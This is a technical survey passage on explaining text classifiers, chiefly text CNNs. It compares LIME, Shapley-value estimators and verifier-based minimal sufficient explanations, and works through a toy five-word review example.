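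Ribeiro and colleagues showed how such explanations can be useful by applying LIME to a support vector machine that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94 per cent of the held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one post rested on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. A reader who sees these words in the explanation knows that the classifier will not be as accurate on other texts.

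The documentation of the software package ELI5, in *black box text classifiers*, checks this kind of explanation by deleting several words at once and running the classifier again. Without "kidney", "stones", "medication" and three other words, a newsgroup post received a probability of only 0.376 for sci.med, below the 0.414 for soc.religion.christian. The check takes one extra model evaluation and, unlike leave-one-out deletion, can detect the effect of words that provide overlapping evidence.

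### The linear fit on the five-word text

In the running example, only "excellent" and "great" affect the output, so the simplest version of LIME uses the four subsets of these two words and gives them equal weight. A word's coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "excellent" this is (3 + 3)/2 − (2 + 0)/2 = 2, and for "great" it is (3 + 2)/2 − (3 + 0)/2 = 1. The intercept is 0.5.

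| Of "great" and "excellent", the text keeps | Classifier | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| both | 3 | 3.5 |
| only "excellent" | 3 | 2.5 |
| only "great" | 2 | 1.5 |
| neither | 0 | 0.5 |

"Great" now gets credit, because half of the comparisons use texts from which "excellent" is already missing. But the linear model is wrong by 0.5 in every row, including the row for the intact text, because a sum of separate contributions can't express that the second word of praise adds nothing to the first. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where a classifier is very non-linear, and suggest estimating the fit on the samples and showing it to the user. Here the linear model accounts for five sixths of the variance in the outputs, so the fit looks good even though every prediction is wrong.

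### What the coefficients converge to

LIME draws its samples at random, but Mardaoui and Garreau prove that with enough samples its coefficients settle close to a fixed vector. They give a formula for this vector, which depends only on the classifier, the text and the settings. Their analysis leaves out the selection of K words.

Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem requires too many samples to be of practical use. The number grows as d⁹ · e^(10/ν²), where d is the number of distinct words and ν is the bandwidth. For 20 distinct words and the default bandwidth, it exceeds 10⁸⁰. Far fewer samples can evidently be enough. When Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, using the default 5,000 samples, the coefficients agreed well with the formula.

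The formula is linear in the classifier, so the limiting coefficients for the sum of two functions are the sums of their separate coefficients. Because a text CNN's category score is a weighted sum of pooled filter values plus a constant, LIME's limiting explanation of that score is the same weighted sum of the explanations for single filters. This does not hold for the probability after softmax, which is what LIME normally explains.

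Mardaoui and Garreau also work out simple cases in which the right answer is known:

- If the classifier only reports whether one particular word is present, that word gets 1 and all others get 0.
- If it reports whether several particular words are all present, those words get large coefficients and the others get coefficients near zero.
- For a small decision tree that answers 1 if "food" is present, or if "about" and "everything" both are, the three words stand out, and "food", which the tree checks first, gets the most.
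- For a linear classifier, a word's coefficient is about 1.36 times its weight multiplied by its input value. This result assumes a very large bandwidth, though it also matched experiments with the default.

For the five-word text, the toy classifier's output is 3z_e + 2z_g − 2z_e·z_g, where z_e and z_g are 1 when "excellent" and "great" are present and 0 when they are deleted. The first two terms contribute 3 to the score of "excellent" and 2 to that of "great". For the product z_e·z_g, the formula with five distinct words and the default bandwidth gives about 0.65 to each of these two words and −0.04 to each of the others. Multiplying these values by −2 and adding the contributions gives scores of 1.7 for "excellent", 0.7 for "great" and 0.1 for each remaining word. The filter ignores "plot", "and" and "cast", so their small scores come entirely from fitting a linear model to a maximum.

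With equal weights for all samples, the same calculation gives 2.1 and 1.1 for the two words of praise. In this example, the bandwidth changes the size of the scores but not their order. In other cases, it can also change a score's sign. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" counted against the category at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the scores converge to different values at different bandwidths.

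The worked examples use classifiers that take a weighted count of each word and so ignore word order. The general formula depends only on the classifier's output for each shortened text, so it should also hold for a text CNN. But none of these studies uses it to derive how LIME behaves on a network with hundreds of overlapping maxima.

### How much the explanations vary

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how much LIME's explanations vary for the same text and classifier. They ran LIME on the same documents with between 1,000 and 7,000 samples and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. The classifiers were the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, each trained on three datasets.

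| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Average similarity to the default explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Statements labelled for gender bias | 11 | 82.0% |
| Symptoms and diagnoses | 29 | 84.0% |
| IMDB film reviews | 230 | 71.5% |

For longer texts, LIME has to estimate more coefficients from the same number of samples. For film reviews, small changes in the sample size made a large difference below about 4,000 samples, and beyond that more samples brought smaller gains. Burger and colleagues also found that, with 4,500 samples, 82 to 83 per cent of a film review's five highest-ranked words stayed in the top five when LIME explained the same review again, so a reader should expect about one of the five to change.

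They then tried to disturb the explanations on purpose. Their program, XAIFooler, replaces less important words with similar ones, up to a tenth of the text, and keeps a replacement only if the explanation changes and the prediction doesn't. In one description of symptoms, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved the word "joint" (in "joint pain") from third to eleventh in the explanation's ranking, while the predicted diagnosis remained peptic ulcers. On film reviews, the share of top-five words that stayed in the top five fell to between 72 and 75 per cent. The top five lost about half a word more than it does through LIME's own randomness. This is a modest effect, but the average shift in rank roughly doubled.

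Small sample sizes can exaggerate LIME's instability. Burger and colleagues argue that this happened in an earlier study that used 500 samples, and *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) also suggests that earlier work may have underestimated LIME's stability. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of the method's many variants, still lists stability as a research gap.

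Burger and colleagues did not find the source of the instability or test whether some kinds of classifier make it worse, so their percentages may not apply to text CNNs. For very short texts, the sampling noise is easy to avoid with any classifier. A text with 11 distinct words has 2,048 subsets, so one can run the classifier on all of them and weight each by how often LIME would draw it. This takes fewer runs than the default 5,000 and gives the same answer every time.

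There is less evidence on text CNNs themselves. In *Developing and Assessing a Human-Understandable Metric for Evaluating Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Silva, Sbrana and colleagues (2023) trained networks of Kim's design on English film reviews and Brazilian customer reviews and explained their predictions with LIME. They graded the explanations as insufficient, good or excellent by how much the classifier's probability shifted when they removed the highlighted words. Recall for the two better grades was between 80.29 and 98.19 per cent against grades based on a logistic regression, and between 82.03 and 94.37 per cent against human judgements of single-word explanations.

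This is weak support for LIME's faithfulness. Recall doesn't count the bad explanations that a metric rates as good, so a metric that rated every explanation as good would score very well. Also, a logistic regression may rely on different words than the CNN does.

### Texts nobody writes

When LIME deletes ten words at random from a 20-word review, the remaining words rarely form a sentence, and the classifier saw few texts like this in training. Its output for such a fragment may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles real reviews, yet LIME bases its scores mostly on these outputs. Parola, Jahromi and colleagues object in *Explaining Transformers Through Similarity Difference and Uniqueness Masks* that masking words often breaks the dependencies between them, which leads to explanations that separate words that belong together.

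Parola and colleagues write about transformers, where one missing word can affect the representation of every other word. In a text CNN, a missing word affects only the windows that contained it, so a filter of width one is unaffected by the loss of a neighbouring word. The objection still partly applies to wider filters. LIME removes the words and closes the gaps, so an n-gram that the text never contained can give a filter its highest score. Replacing the removed words with zero vectors prevents this by keeping the gaps open.

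One can also reply that the classifier computes an output for every fragment, so a faithful explanation should describe those outputs too. This is convincing if the purpose is to find faults in the model. It is less convincing if someone wants to know why the classifier accepted one well-formed review, since its behaviour on fragments may never matter in use. For customs descriptions of a few words, the distinction is small because many real inputs are already fragments.

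LIME partly addresses this by giving more weight to texts with few deletions. A narrower bandwidth would favour those texts more strongly, but the fit would then depend mostly on fewer samples, making the coefficients noisier.

Another approach is to have a language model write natural variants of the text. Rychener and colleagues (2020) call this promising but note that the results depend heavily on the generator's quality. If the generator rarely produces certain variants, the explanation can't reflect how the classifier treats them. They examine removing whole sentences instead, and cite concurrent work in which sentence-level explanations were more robust and varied less between runs than word-level ones. The remaining text at least consists of complete sentences. But a one-sentence review then gets a single score, so the reader can't see how individual words affected the classification.

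### Scoring every word on its own

The deletion methods described so far remove words from a full text. Shakeel (2020), in *Local vs. Global Interpretations for NLP*, instead runs the classifier on texts that contain a single word. The resulting WordsWorth scores had been proposed as a measure of word importance, and Shakeel uses them to explain a CNN trained on IMDB film reviews. Shakeel argues that leave-one-out deletion explains text classifiers well and that the single-word scores approximate its results.

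The procedure runs the classifier on each word of the vocabulary, in principle at every position in the input. With max-pooling over the whole text, the position should make little difference except near the edges, so one run per word is enough. For the newsgroup study's vocabulary of 70,631 words, this takes about as many runs as 14 LIME explanations. The results form a table, and a text can then be explained by looking up its words, without running the classifier again. The table is also a global explanation, whereas combining many LIME explanations into a global one takes thousands of runs per text.

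Shakeel compares the scores with LIME's, both for single reviews and for the whole model, and concludes that they give valid insights into the network. But Shakeel also calls the study work in progress and asks for further tests of the method's usefulness, so the claim is best read as a proposal.

In the five-word example, the single-word scores are 3 for "excellent", 2 for "great" and 0 for the rest. Leave-one-out deletion gives 1 for "excellent" and 0 for every other word. Both methods rank "excellent" above "great", but the single-word scores are too large to approximate the deletion scores well, because max-pooling has no other words to select from when a word is scored alone. The approximation should be better in texts where each filter responds to only one word.

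A table of single words also leaves out what filters wider than one word can detect. Suppose a filter of width two adds 2 for "good" in its second position, −3 for "not" in its first, and 0 otherwise. On its own, "good" scores 2 and "not" scores 0. In the text "not good", the contributions sum to −1, so the filter outputs 0 after ReLU, but the table still lists 2 for "good". Leave-one-out deletion gives "good" 0 and "not" −2, because replacing "not" with a zero vector raises the output to 2.

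## Shapley values for words: a film-review classifier

Leave-one-out deletion measures a word's effect when all the other words are present, and a single-word score measures it when none are. The Shapley value averages the word's effect over these two cases and every combination in between. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. Here the partners are the words of a text and the proceeds are the classifier's output. The same formula can divide an output among a network's filters.

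### The formula and its axioms

Let v(S) be the output when the text keeps only the words in the set S and the reference input replaces the rest. In a text of d words, the Shapley value of word i is

φ_i = Σ_(S without i) [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

The difference at the end is the word's marginal contribution to S, or how much adding word i to S changes the output. The fraction is the chance that exactly the words in S come before word i in a random order. The formula therefore gives the change in output from adding word i, averaged over all orders in which the words could be added to an empty text.

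In "great plot and excellent cast", "excellent" raises the output from 0 to 3 if it is added before "great", and from 2 to 3 if it is added after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the Shapley value of "excellent" is 2. "Great" raises the output by 2 if it is added before "excellent" and by nothing if it is added after, so its value is 1. The other three words get 0.

*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* lists three axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

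- Additivity: the values of all words add up to the output for the full text minus the output for the empty one.
- Equal contributions: two words that have the same effect on every subset of the other words get the same value.
- Monotonicity: if a word's marginal contribution to every subset is at least as large in one model as in another, its value is at least as large too.

Each method in the earlier cases violates at least one of these properties. Leave-one-out scores don't add up to the output. In "excellent plot and excellent cast", the two copies of "excellent" are interchangeable, but LRP gives 3 to one and 0 to the other. Each has a Shapley value of 1.5. LIME gave about 0.1 to words that the filter ignores, whereas a word that never changes the output has a Shapley value of exactly 0.

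The axioms don't settle which output to divide or what replaces a missing word, so the values still depend on both choices.

The difficulty is the number of subsets, which doubles with each added word because every earlier subset can be kept as it is or extended with the new word. The five-word example has 32 subsets, a 20-word sentence has about a million, and a 326-word review has about 10⁹⁸.

### Sampling orders and sampling subsets

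Permutation sampling, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed in 2010, averages the marginal contributions over a random sample of word orders. Each order gives a contribution for every word and takes d − 1 model evaluations, in addition to the runs on the full and empty text, which all orders share. The contributions within an order always add up to the correct total, so additivity holds even with a small sample.

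The individual values converge slowly. In the example, each order gives "excellent" a value of either 3 or 1, so an average over 25 orders is typically off by 0.2. Halving that error takes four times as many orders. For a 326-word review, even 25 orders require about 8,100 evaluations.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, obtains the values from a linear regression. It follows LIME's procedure but uses different weights for the subsets of words:

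w(S) = (d − 1) / [(d choose |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)].

KernelSHAP gives the most weight to subsets that are nearly full or nearly empty, because these show most clearly what one word does, whereas LIME favours subsets close to the full text. In a 20-word text, a one-word subset has about 49,000 times the weight of a ten-word subset. But there are far more ten-word subsets, so a program that draws subsets in proportion to their weight will pick a one-word subset only about five times as often as a ten-word one.

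The formula divides by zero for the full and the empty text. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, therefore constrain the regression coefficients to add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for these two texts. The coefficients are exactly the Shapley values when the regression includes all subsets, and estimates when it includes only a sample.

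For the two words that matter in the example, KernelSHAP minimises (3 − a)² + (2 − b)² subject to a + b = 3, which gives a = 2 and b = 1. The simplest version of LIME gave the same two coefficients, but its intercept made its prediction for the intact text wrong. KernelSHAP predicts that text correctly, but for the texts that keep only one of the two words, it predicts 2 and 1 instead of 3 and 2.

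### Using only the neighbouring words

In *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, Chen, Song, Wainwright and Jordan look for an approximation that needs less computation and doesn't depend on random draws. One of their test models is a text CNN trained on 25,000 IMDB film reviews, which average 325.6 words. It classified 90.1 per cent of another 25,000 reviews correctly. The network represents each word as a vector of 50 numbers and has 250 filters of width three. Unlike Kim's, it has a further layer of 250 units between max-pooling and the output. Its 351,002 parameters imply a vocabulary of 5,000 words.

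L-Shapley applies the Shapley formula to a word and the k words on either side of it, and replaces all other words with the reference input. This neighbourhood has up to 2k + 1 words and therefore up to 2^(2k+1) subsets. Half of these also belong to the previous word's neighbourhood, so scoring all d words takes about 2^(2k) · d evaluations, or 4d for k = 1, 16d for k = 2 and 64d for k = 3. The number of evaluations grows linearly with the length of the text but exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood.

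C-Shapley uses only unbroken stretches of words within the neighbourhood, which further reduces the number of model evaluations, to the order of k²d. It gives a stretch of u words the weight 2/[(u + 2)(u + 1)u]. These weights come from the Myerson value, a variant of the Shapley value for players who can cooperate only if a chain of links connects them. Using it for text means assuming that separate stretches contribute independently and that their contributions add up.

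With filters of width three, a word can share an n-gram only with words up to two positions away, so L-Shapley with k = 2 covers every combination that the filters can score together. With k = 1, it scores "not" in "not very good" without including "good" and misses the negation.

The team compared these methods with LIME, KernelSHAP and permutation sampling, allowing each 4d evaluations per text. That was enough for L-Shapley with k = 1 and for a version of C-Shapley that fits a regression to all stretches of up to four words. The paper states that this budget stays under 1,000 evaluations, but the film reviews average 325.6 words, which gives about 1,300. The averages for the other two datasets are under the limit, at 173 and 434 evaluations.

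The team used every method to explain the logarithm of the predicted category's probability, with padding as the reference input. They then replaced the highest-scoring words with padding and measured the average fall in the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), over 1,000 test texts. They took a larger fall as a sign of a better explanation.

| Classifier | Best | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Text CNN, film reviews | L-Shapley | LIME, KernelSHAP and C-Shapley slightly worse |
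| Deeper CNN that reads characters, news articles | L-Shapley and C-Shapley | all other methods worse |
| Recurrent network, questions and answers | C-Shapley, by a wide margin | LIME second; L-Shapley, KernelSHAP and permutation sampling poor |

The team suggests that L-Shapley did badly on the recurrent network because that network picks up longer phrases, which a neighbourhood of one word on each side can't cover. The differences are small for the text CNN, so there is only weak evidence that using neighbourhoods improves on LIME for that model.

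The small budget also puts the sampling methods at a disadvantage. With 4d evaluations, permutation sampling can sample only about four orders. In the five-word example, four random orders would rank "great" above "excellent" one time in 16, and rank them equal four times in 16. A larger budget would narrow the gap, since the sampling methods converge to the Shapley values and L-Shapley with a fixed k doesn't.

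### When distant words compete

L-Shapley assumes that words far apart hardly affect each other's contributions. Max-pooling violates this assumption, because it keeps only each filter's highest activation across all n-grams in the text. In the five-word example, "great" and "excellent" are three positions apart. With k = 1 or k = 2, neither is in the other's neighbourhood, so L-Shapley scores each as if the other were missing.

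| Method, applied to the output itself | "excellent" | "great" | Sum over all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| L-Shapley, k = 1 or 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| L-Shapley, k = 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C-Shapley, k = 1 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 2.43 |
| C-Shapley, whole text, weights adjusted for its ends | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

With k = 1, the L-Shapley scores add up to 5, although the output is only 3. The method becomes exact at k = 3, which covers the distance between the two words, but it then needs all 32 subsets. In a long review, two competing phrases may be 200 words apart, and a k large enough to cover that distance would require too much computation.

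C-Shapley isn't exact even when its neighbourhood is the whole text, because "great" and "excellent" are in the same unbroken stretch only if "plot" and "and" are also present. So "excellent" gets the smaller contribution of 1 in only a quarter of the orders, instead of half. The scores for k = 1 are low because, with such a small neighbourhood, the published weights for a word in the middle of a text add up to only 8/15. These scores are useful for ranking words but not as shares of the output.

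Competition can also change the ranking. Suppose a review contains "excellent" twice, far apart, and "moving" once. One filter scores "excellent" 3, another scores "moving" 2, and the output is the sum of the two maxima, 5. The Shapley values are 2 for "moving" and 1.5 for each "excellent". L-Shapley with k = 1 reverses the order, giving 2 for "moving" and 3 for each "excellent". Reviewers often repeat their praise, so this should happen regularly.

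The log-odds test isn't designed to detect such errors. The classifier's output for this review starts at 5. Deleting the words one at a time in order of their exact Shapley values gives outputs of 3, 3 and 0, while L-Shapley's order gives 5, 2 and 0. The exact order does better after one deletion, but L-Shapley's does better after two. A good result on the test is therefore no evidence that a method's scores are close to the Shapley values.

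The paper proves bounds on the error under an independence assumption. It measures the dependence between two sets of words by the average absolute value of log[P(X,Y)/(P(X)P(Y))], which is 0 only if the two are independent. Suppose a word's dependence on distant words is at most ε given any of the nearby words, whether or not the category is also known. L-Shapley is then off by at most 4ε on average over texts. The bound for C-Shapley is 6ε, and it also requires the word to be nearly independent of everything that doesn't touch the stretch around it.

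With max-pooling, knowing the category can make independent words dependent. Suppose "excellent" and "great" each occur in half of all texts, independently and far apart, and a text is positive if it contains at least one of them. A positive text without "excellent" must then contain "great". The dependence given the category is 0.27 (in natural logarithms), so the bound is 1.1. That is about twice the average amount to be divided among the words, 0.56, so the guarantee is not useful here.

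### How hard the exact values are

Computing Shapley values directly from the formula takes exponential time. A better algorithm can avoid this for some models, but very probably not for others.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, study Shapley values in which random draws replace missing features. They prove that, if the features are independent, computing these values is as hard as computing the model's average output. The values add up to the model's output minus its average output, so subtracting their sum from the model's output gives the average. Conversely, one can find the Shapley values by computing the average several times with shifted probabilities and solving a system of linear equations.

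The average is easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and random forests. For logistic regression and networks with sigmoid functions, computing it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Nobody knows an algorithm for such problems that avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most researchers believe none exists.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* that, for some simple models, approximating Shapley values is no easier than computing them exactly. One such model is a formula that is true if at least one of several conditions holds, such as a rule that calls a text positive if it contains any pair from a list of word pairs. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a small error relative to the size of the Shapley value. For formulas of this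 general type, even determining which of two features has the higher value is intractable. Permutation sampling can still make the error small relative to the range of the output, but this may not be enough to rank two words with similar values.

Arenas and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm for a large class of logical circuits. It includes binary decision trees, but not text CNNs.

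Explanations of text usually replace a missing word with a fixed reference input rather than random draws. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) also covers this simpler variant. It gives polynomial-time algorithms for linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles that predict numbers, and weighted automata, which read a sequence with a finite memory. Computing Shapley values remains hard for sigmoid networks, recurrent ReLU networks and tree ensembles that classify by voting.

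Their proof for sigmoid networks starts from weighted voting. It is known to be hard to determine whether a voter can ever change the result, and a steep sigmoid of a weighted sum imitates such a vote. A text CNN with two categories and one filter for each distinct word can do the same, because its softmax output is a sigmoid of a weighted sum over the words present. An efficient exact method for the probability is therefore unlikely, although none of these papers deals with text CNNs directly.

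In a network of Kim's design, however, the score before softmax is a weighted sum of pooled filter values. The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so one can treat each filter separately. For a filter of width one without a bias, one sorts the words by their positive filter scores, splits the maximum into the steps between successive scores, and divides each step equally among the words that reach it. In the example, "great" and "excellent" share the step from 0 to 2, and "excellent" alone gets the step from 2 to 3. This gives the exact Shapley values, 1 and 2, without running through any subsets.

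Wider filters take more work, but a program can go through the text word by word and count how many subsets of each size keep all n-gram scores below a given level. It only has to store which of the last few words are present, since no n-gram extends further back. The number of steps then grows polynomially with the length of the text, which is consistent with the result for weighted automata. The method needs a fixed reference input and doesn't work if the remaining words move together to fill the gaps. It also fails for the IMDB classifier, whose extra layer combines the pooled values non-linearly.

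Other recent results make exact Shapley values tractable for more models, but not for ordinary text CNNs. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) compute exact values for tensor trains, which represent a function as a chain of small arrays of numbers. They use this to study binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. The computation takes polynomial time if the network's width is fixed, but it is hard even with a single hidden layer if the width can grow. This is unfavourable for text CNNs, which are shallow and wide.

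*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) fits a tensor network to the model and computes Shapley values that are exact only for this surrogate. The number of runs grows with the number of features times a polynomial in the surrogate's size. The method was 25 to 1,000 times faster than sampling at similar accuracy, but the tests used tables of numerical data. *Verified SHAP* (2026) aims to prove bounds on a neural network's exact Shapley values.

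### Estimates that change with the random seed

In practice, people who explain text classifiers rely on sampling, so their results depend on the random seed. To measure how much, Yang and colleagues explained a BERT classifier's predictions for 500 restaurant reviews with five different seeds. They compared the resulting word rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means that two seeds gave the same order and 0 means that the orders were unrelated.

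| Method | Rank correlation between seeds | Top-five words in common | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.92 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.47 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.40 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.29 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.72 |

With 200 samples, a typical number in the literature, two explanations of the same review share about one of their five most important words. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the correlations for KernelSHAP ranged from 0.06 to 0.76. Stability fell as texts got longer, already clearly at 20 tokens.

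The rank correlation somewhat overstates the problem for a reader, because most words in a review have values close to zero and their order is mostly noise that nobody would act on. The overlap among the top five words is more relevant, and it is still poor below several thousand samples. The average squared difference between explanations does not reveal the problem. With 25 samples it rounds to 0.00, even though the rankings have almost nothing in common.

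Yang and colleagues studied only transformers, so these percentages may not apply to text CNNs. The computation needed for extra samples certainly differs between the two. One normal pass of the IMDB network over a 326-word review takes about 12 million multiplications in the filters. If the products are stored, as for LIME, each further subset needs only about 160,000 additions and 63,000 multiplications, plus the comparisons for max-pooling. Several thousand samples are then practical, and an explanation based on 200 would be hard to justify.

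### Training a model to predict the values

If sampling is slow, one can do it in advance for some texts and train a second model to predict the results for new texts. Yang and colleagues computed Shapley values for 25,000 restaurant reviews by permutation sampling with 25 orders. They then trained a BERT model to predict the value of every token in a review. This explainer takes less than 50 milliseconds per text and doesn't run the classifier.

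On new restaurant reviews, the explainer's rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with those from permutation sampling. KernelSHAP reached 0.24 with 200 samples, 0.51 with 2,000 and 0.70 with 8,000. On the sentence-pair task, the explainer reached 0.42, while KernelSHAP reached 0.60 with 2,000 samples. FastSHAP, an earlier method that also trains an explainer, reached 0.18 on the reviews and 0.23 on the sentence pairs, but the team could give it only 32 samples per text because of limited memory.

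The team also masked the highest-ranked words to see how much the classifier's accuracy fell. The explainer did better than KernelSHAP run with 200 samples but worse than KernelSHAP run with 2,000. It is therefore a good replacement for KernelSHAP only when KernelSHAP would use few samples.

A trained explainer gives the same answer every time, but training another one can produce a different answer. Explainers trained on the same data with different seeds had a correlation of about 0.76 with each other. When each was trained on a different tenth of the data, the correlation was 0.40 to 0.45. Users don't see this variation because they have only one explainer.

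Training the explainer on about 5,000 reviews was enough for good results, but computing their Shapley values, at 184 seconds per review, takes some 255 hours on a single graphics processor. The explainer saves time over KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples only after about 27,500 explanations, and retraining the classifier means starting again. A new subject may not require a new explainer. When the team applied a classifier and explainer trained on restaurant reviews to sentences from film reviews, the correlation was still about 0.50, though they advise against using such explanations without checking them.

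Users can also combine the explainer with sampling by starting from its predictions and adding a few random orders. With two orders on restaurant reviews, this raised the correlation from 0.52 for sampling alone to 0.64. With five orders, it raised the correlation only from 0.69 to 0.71.

An explainer based on BERT makes little sense for a small text CNN. By a rough count, running BERT once on a 326-word review takes as much arithmetic as 2,000 normal runs of the IMDB network, more than the 1,300 that L-Shapley needs. An explainer would have to be far smaller than BERT to reduce the computation.

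*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) avoids the extra runs for systems that defend against manipulated texts by classifying many random subsets of the words and taking a majority vote. Explaining such a system with ordinary Shapley estimates could take more than a million runs, because each of a thousand or more perturbed texts needs its own vote. EnsembleSHAP instead reuses the votes the system has already collected. A word's score is the share of subsets containing it that the system assigned to the predicted category, divided by the number of words in the text. Calculating the scores adds about 0.03 seconds.

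Wang and Jia prove that the scores rank the words in the same order as the Shapley values of the voting system, though the scores are not Shapley values themselves. The scores add up to the predicted category's share of the vote. In the five-word example with random pairs of words, seven of the ten pairs are positive. "Excellent" and "great" get 0.2 each because every pair with either of them is positive. "Plot", "and" and "cast" get 0.1 each, although the filter ignores them, because half of their pairs include "excellent" or "great".

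## Word sets with a guarantee: minimal sufficient explanations

A set of words is sufficient if keeping them guarantees the same prediction under every permitted change to the other words. Suppose the only permitted changes are deletions. In "great plot and excellent cast", "great" and "excellent" are each sufficient alone, because either word keeps the output above the cut-off. "Plot", "and" and "cast" aren't sufficient even together.

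Word scores don't show which words are enough to guarantee the prediction. If the toy classifier's cut-off were 2.5 instead of 1.5, "great" alone would no longer make the text positive, but its Shapley value would still be 1.

The whole text is always sufficient, so researchers look for small sets. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if removing any word makes it insufficient. It is a smallest set if no other sufficient set has fewer words. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes how to find a subset-minimal set. The program starts with all the input features fixed and lets them vary one at a time. It leaves a feature free if the prediction provably stays the same, and otherwise fixes it again.

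The result depends on the order in which the program frees words. In the example, freeing "great" first leaves {excellent}, and freeing "excellent" first leaves {great}. A smaller sufficient set may also exist. If "superb" alone is sufficient, and so are "good" and "fun" together, a program that frees "superb" first ends up with two words instead of one.

### Which changes the guarantee covers

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, look for the cheapest sufficient set. The user gives each word a cost, and the method finds

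E* = argmin Σ_(w in E) cost(w), subject to M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in B_E(t).

M is the classifier and x is the embedding of the text t. B_E(t) contains every version of the text in which the words in E keep their vectors and each remaining word's vector can move within a region around its original position. If the minimization weights all words equally, E* is a smallest sufficient set.

The guarantee covers only changes within these regions, and the team uses two kinds:

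- An ε-ball contains all vectors within distance ε of the word's own vector. It comes from research on images.
- A nearest-neighbour box starts from the k words whose vectors are closest. In each dimension, the box runs from the smallest to the largest value among those vectors.

The box relates more closely to real word substitutions, and the team found k easier to interpret and tune than ε. But the box also contains many vectors that don't match any word, because a point in it can combine the first entry of one neighbour's vector with the second entry of another's. A guarantee for the whole box covers all the neighbours, but the method may have to fix extra words to keep the prediction from changing on vectors that no text can produce.

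The regions must be small for the explanation to be useful. Earlier methods of this type, called abductive explanations, let the free features take any value. La Malfa and colleagues argue that for word embeddings this would usually make the whole text the only sufficient set. Even with ε-balls of radius 0.1, the smallest explanation of one ten-word film review was all ten words. *FAME* (2026), which also limits how far features can change, notes the same problem in image classifiers: on complex tasks, even networks trained for robustness may have provably safe regions of only a few pixels.

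### Checking a set with a verifier

Each region contains infinitely many vectors, so running the classifier on samples can't prove that a set is sufficient. A neural-network verifier is a program that either proves that no input in a region changes the prediction or returns one that does, called a counterexample.

Verifiers often calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. In a nearest-neighbour box, each entry of a word vector lies between two known values. The verifier can find the lowest and highest possible score of every n-gram by taking the end of each range that gives the smaller or larger product. It then carries these bounds through max-pooling and the output layer. If the lowest possible score of the predicted category is above the highest possible score of every other category, the word set is sufficient. If the ranges overlap, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such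 as a ReLU unit being on or off, and tries again, but the number of cases can double with every unit.

La Malfa and colleagues used two verifiers, Marabou and Neurify. Marabou is fast on fully connected ReLU networks, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, but it needs a lot of memory for convolutional ones. Neurify, which uses interval calculations like those just described, handles convolutional networks more efficiently, but it takes inputs as square grids, which suit images better than text.

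### Two ways to search

A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible explanations, so calling the verifier on each one is feasible only for very short texts. La Malfa and colleagues adapted two algorithms that avoid most of these calls.

The first algorithm uses implicit hitting sets. Every sufficient set must contain at least one of the words that a counterexample changes, since otherwise the counterexample would be a permitted change. The algorithm collects these lists of changed words, computes the minimum-cost set that contains at least one word from each list, and passes it to the verifier. It repeats this, adding a list for each new counterexample, until the verifier finds none. The set is then optimal, because any lower-cost set would contain no word from at least one list and so would not be sufficient.

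In the five-word example, the algorithm starts with the empty set. If the first counterexample deletes all five words, the list requires only that the explanation contain at least one word, and the algorithm may next try "plot". A counterexample that deletes only "great" and "excellent" leads directly to one of the two correct answers. The team therefore added a routine that uses random search to find counterexamples with few changed words, without calling the verifier.

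The second algorithm looks for a maximum universal subset, the highest-cost set of words that can all vary at once without changing the prediction. The remaining words form the explanation. The algorithm considers one word at a time, explores both adding it to the free set and leaving it out, and abandons any branch that can't beat the best result so far. It also uses extra verifier calls to rule out words that can't be freed along with those already in the set. In the worst case, it still explores exponentially many sets.

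### Networks, texts and running times

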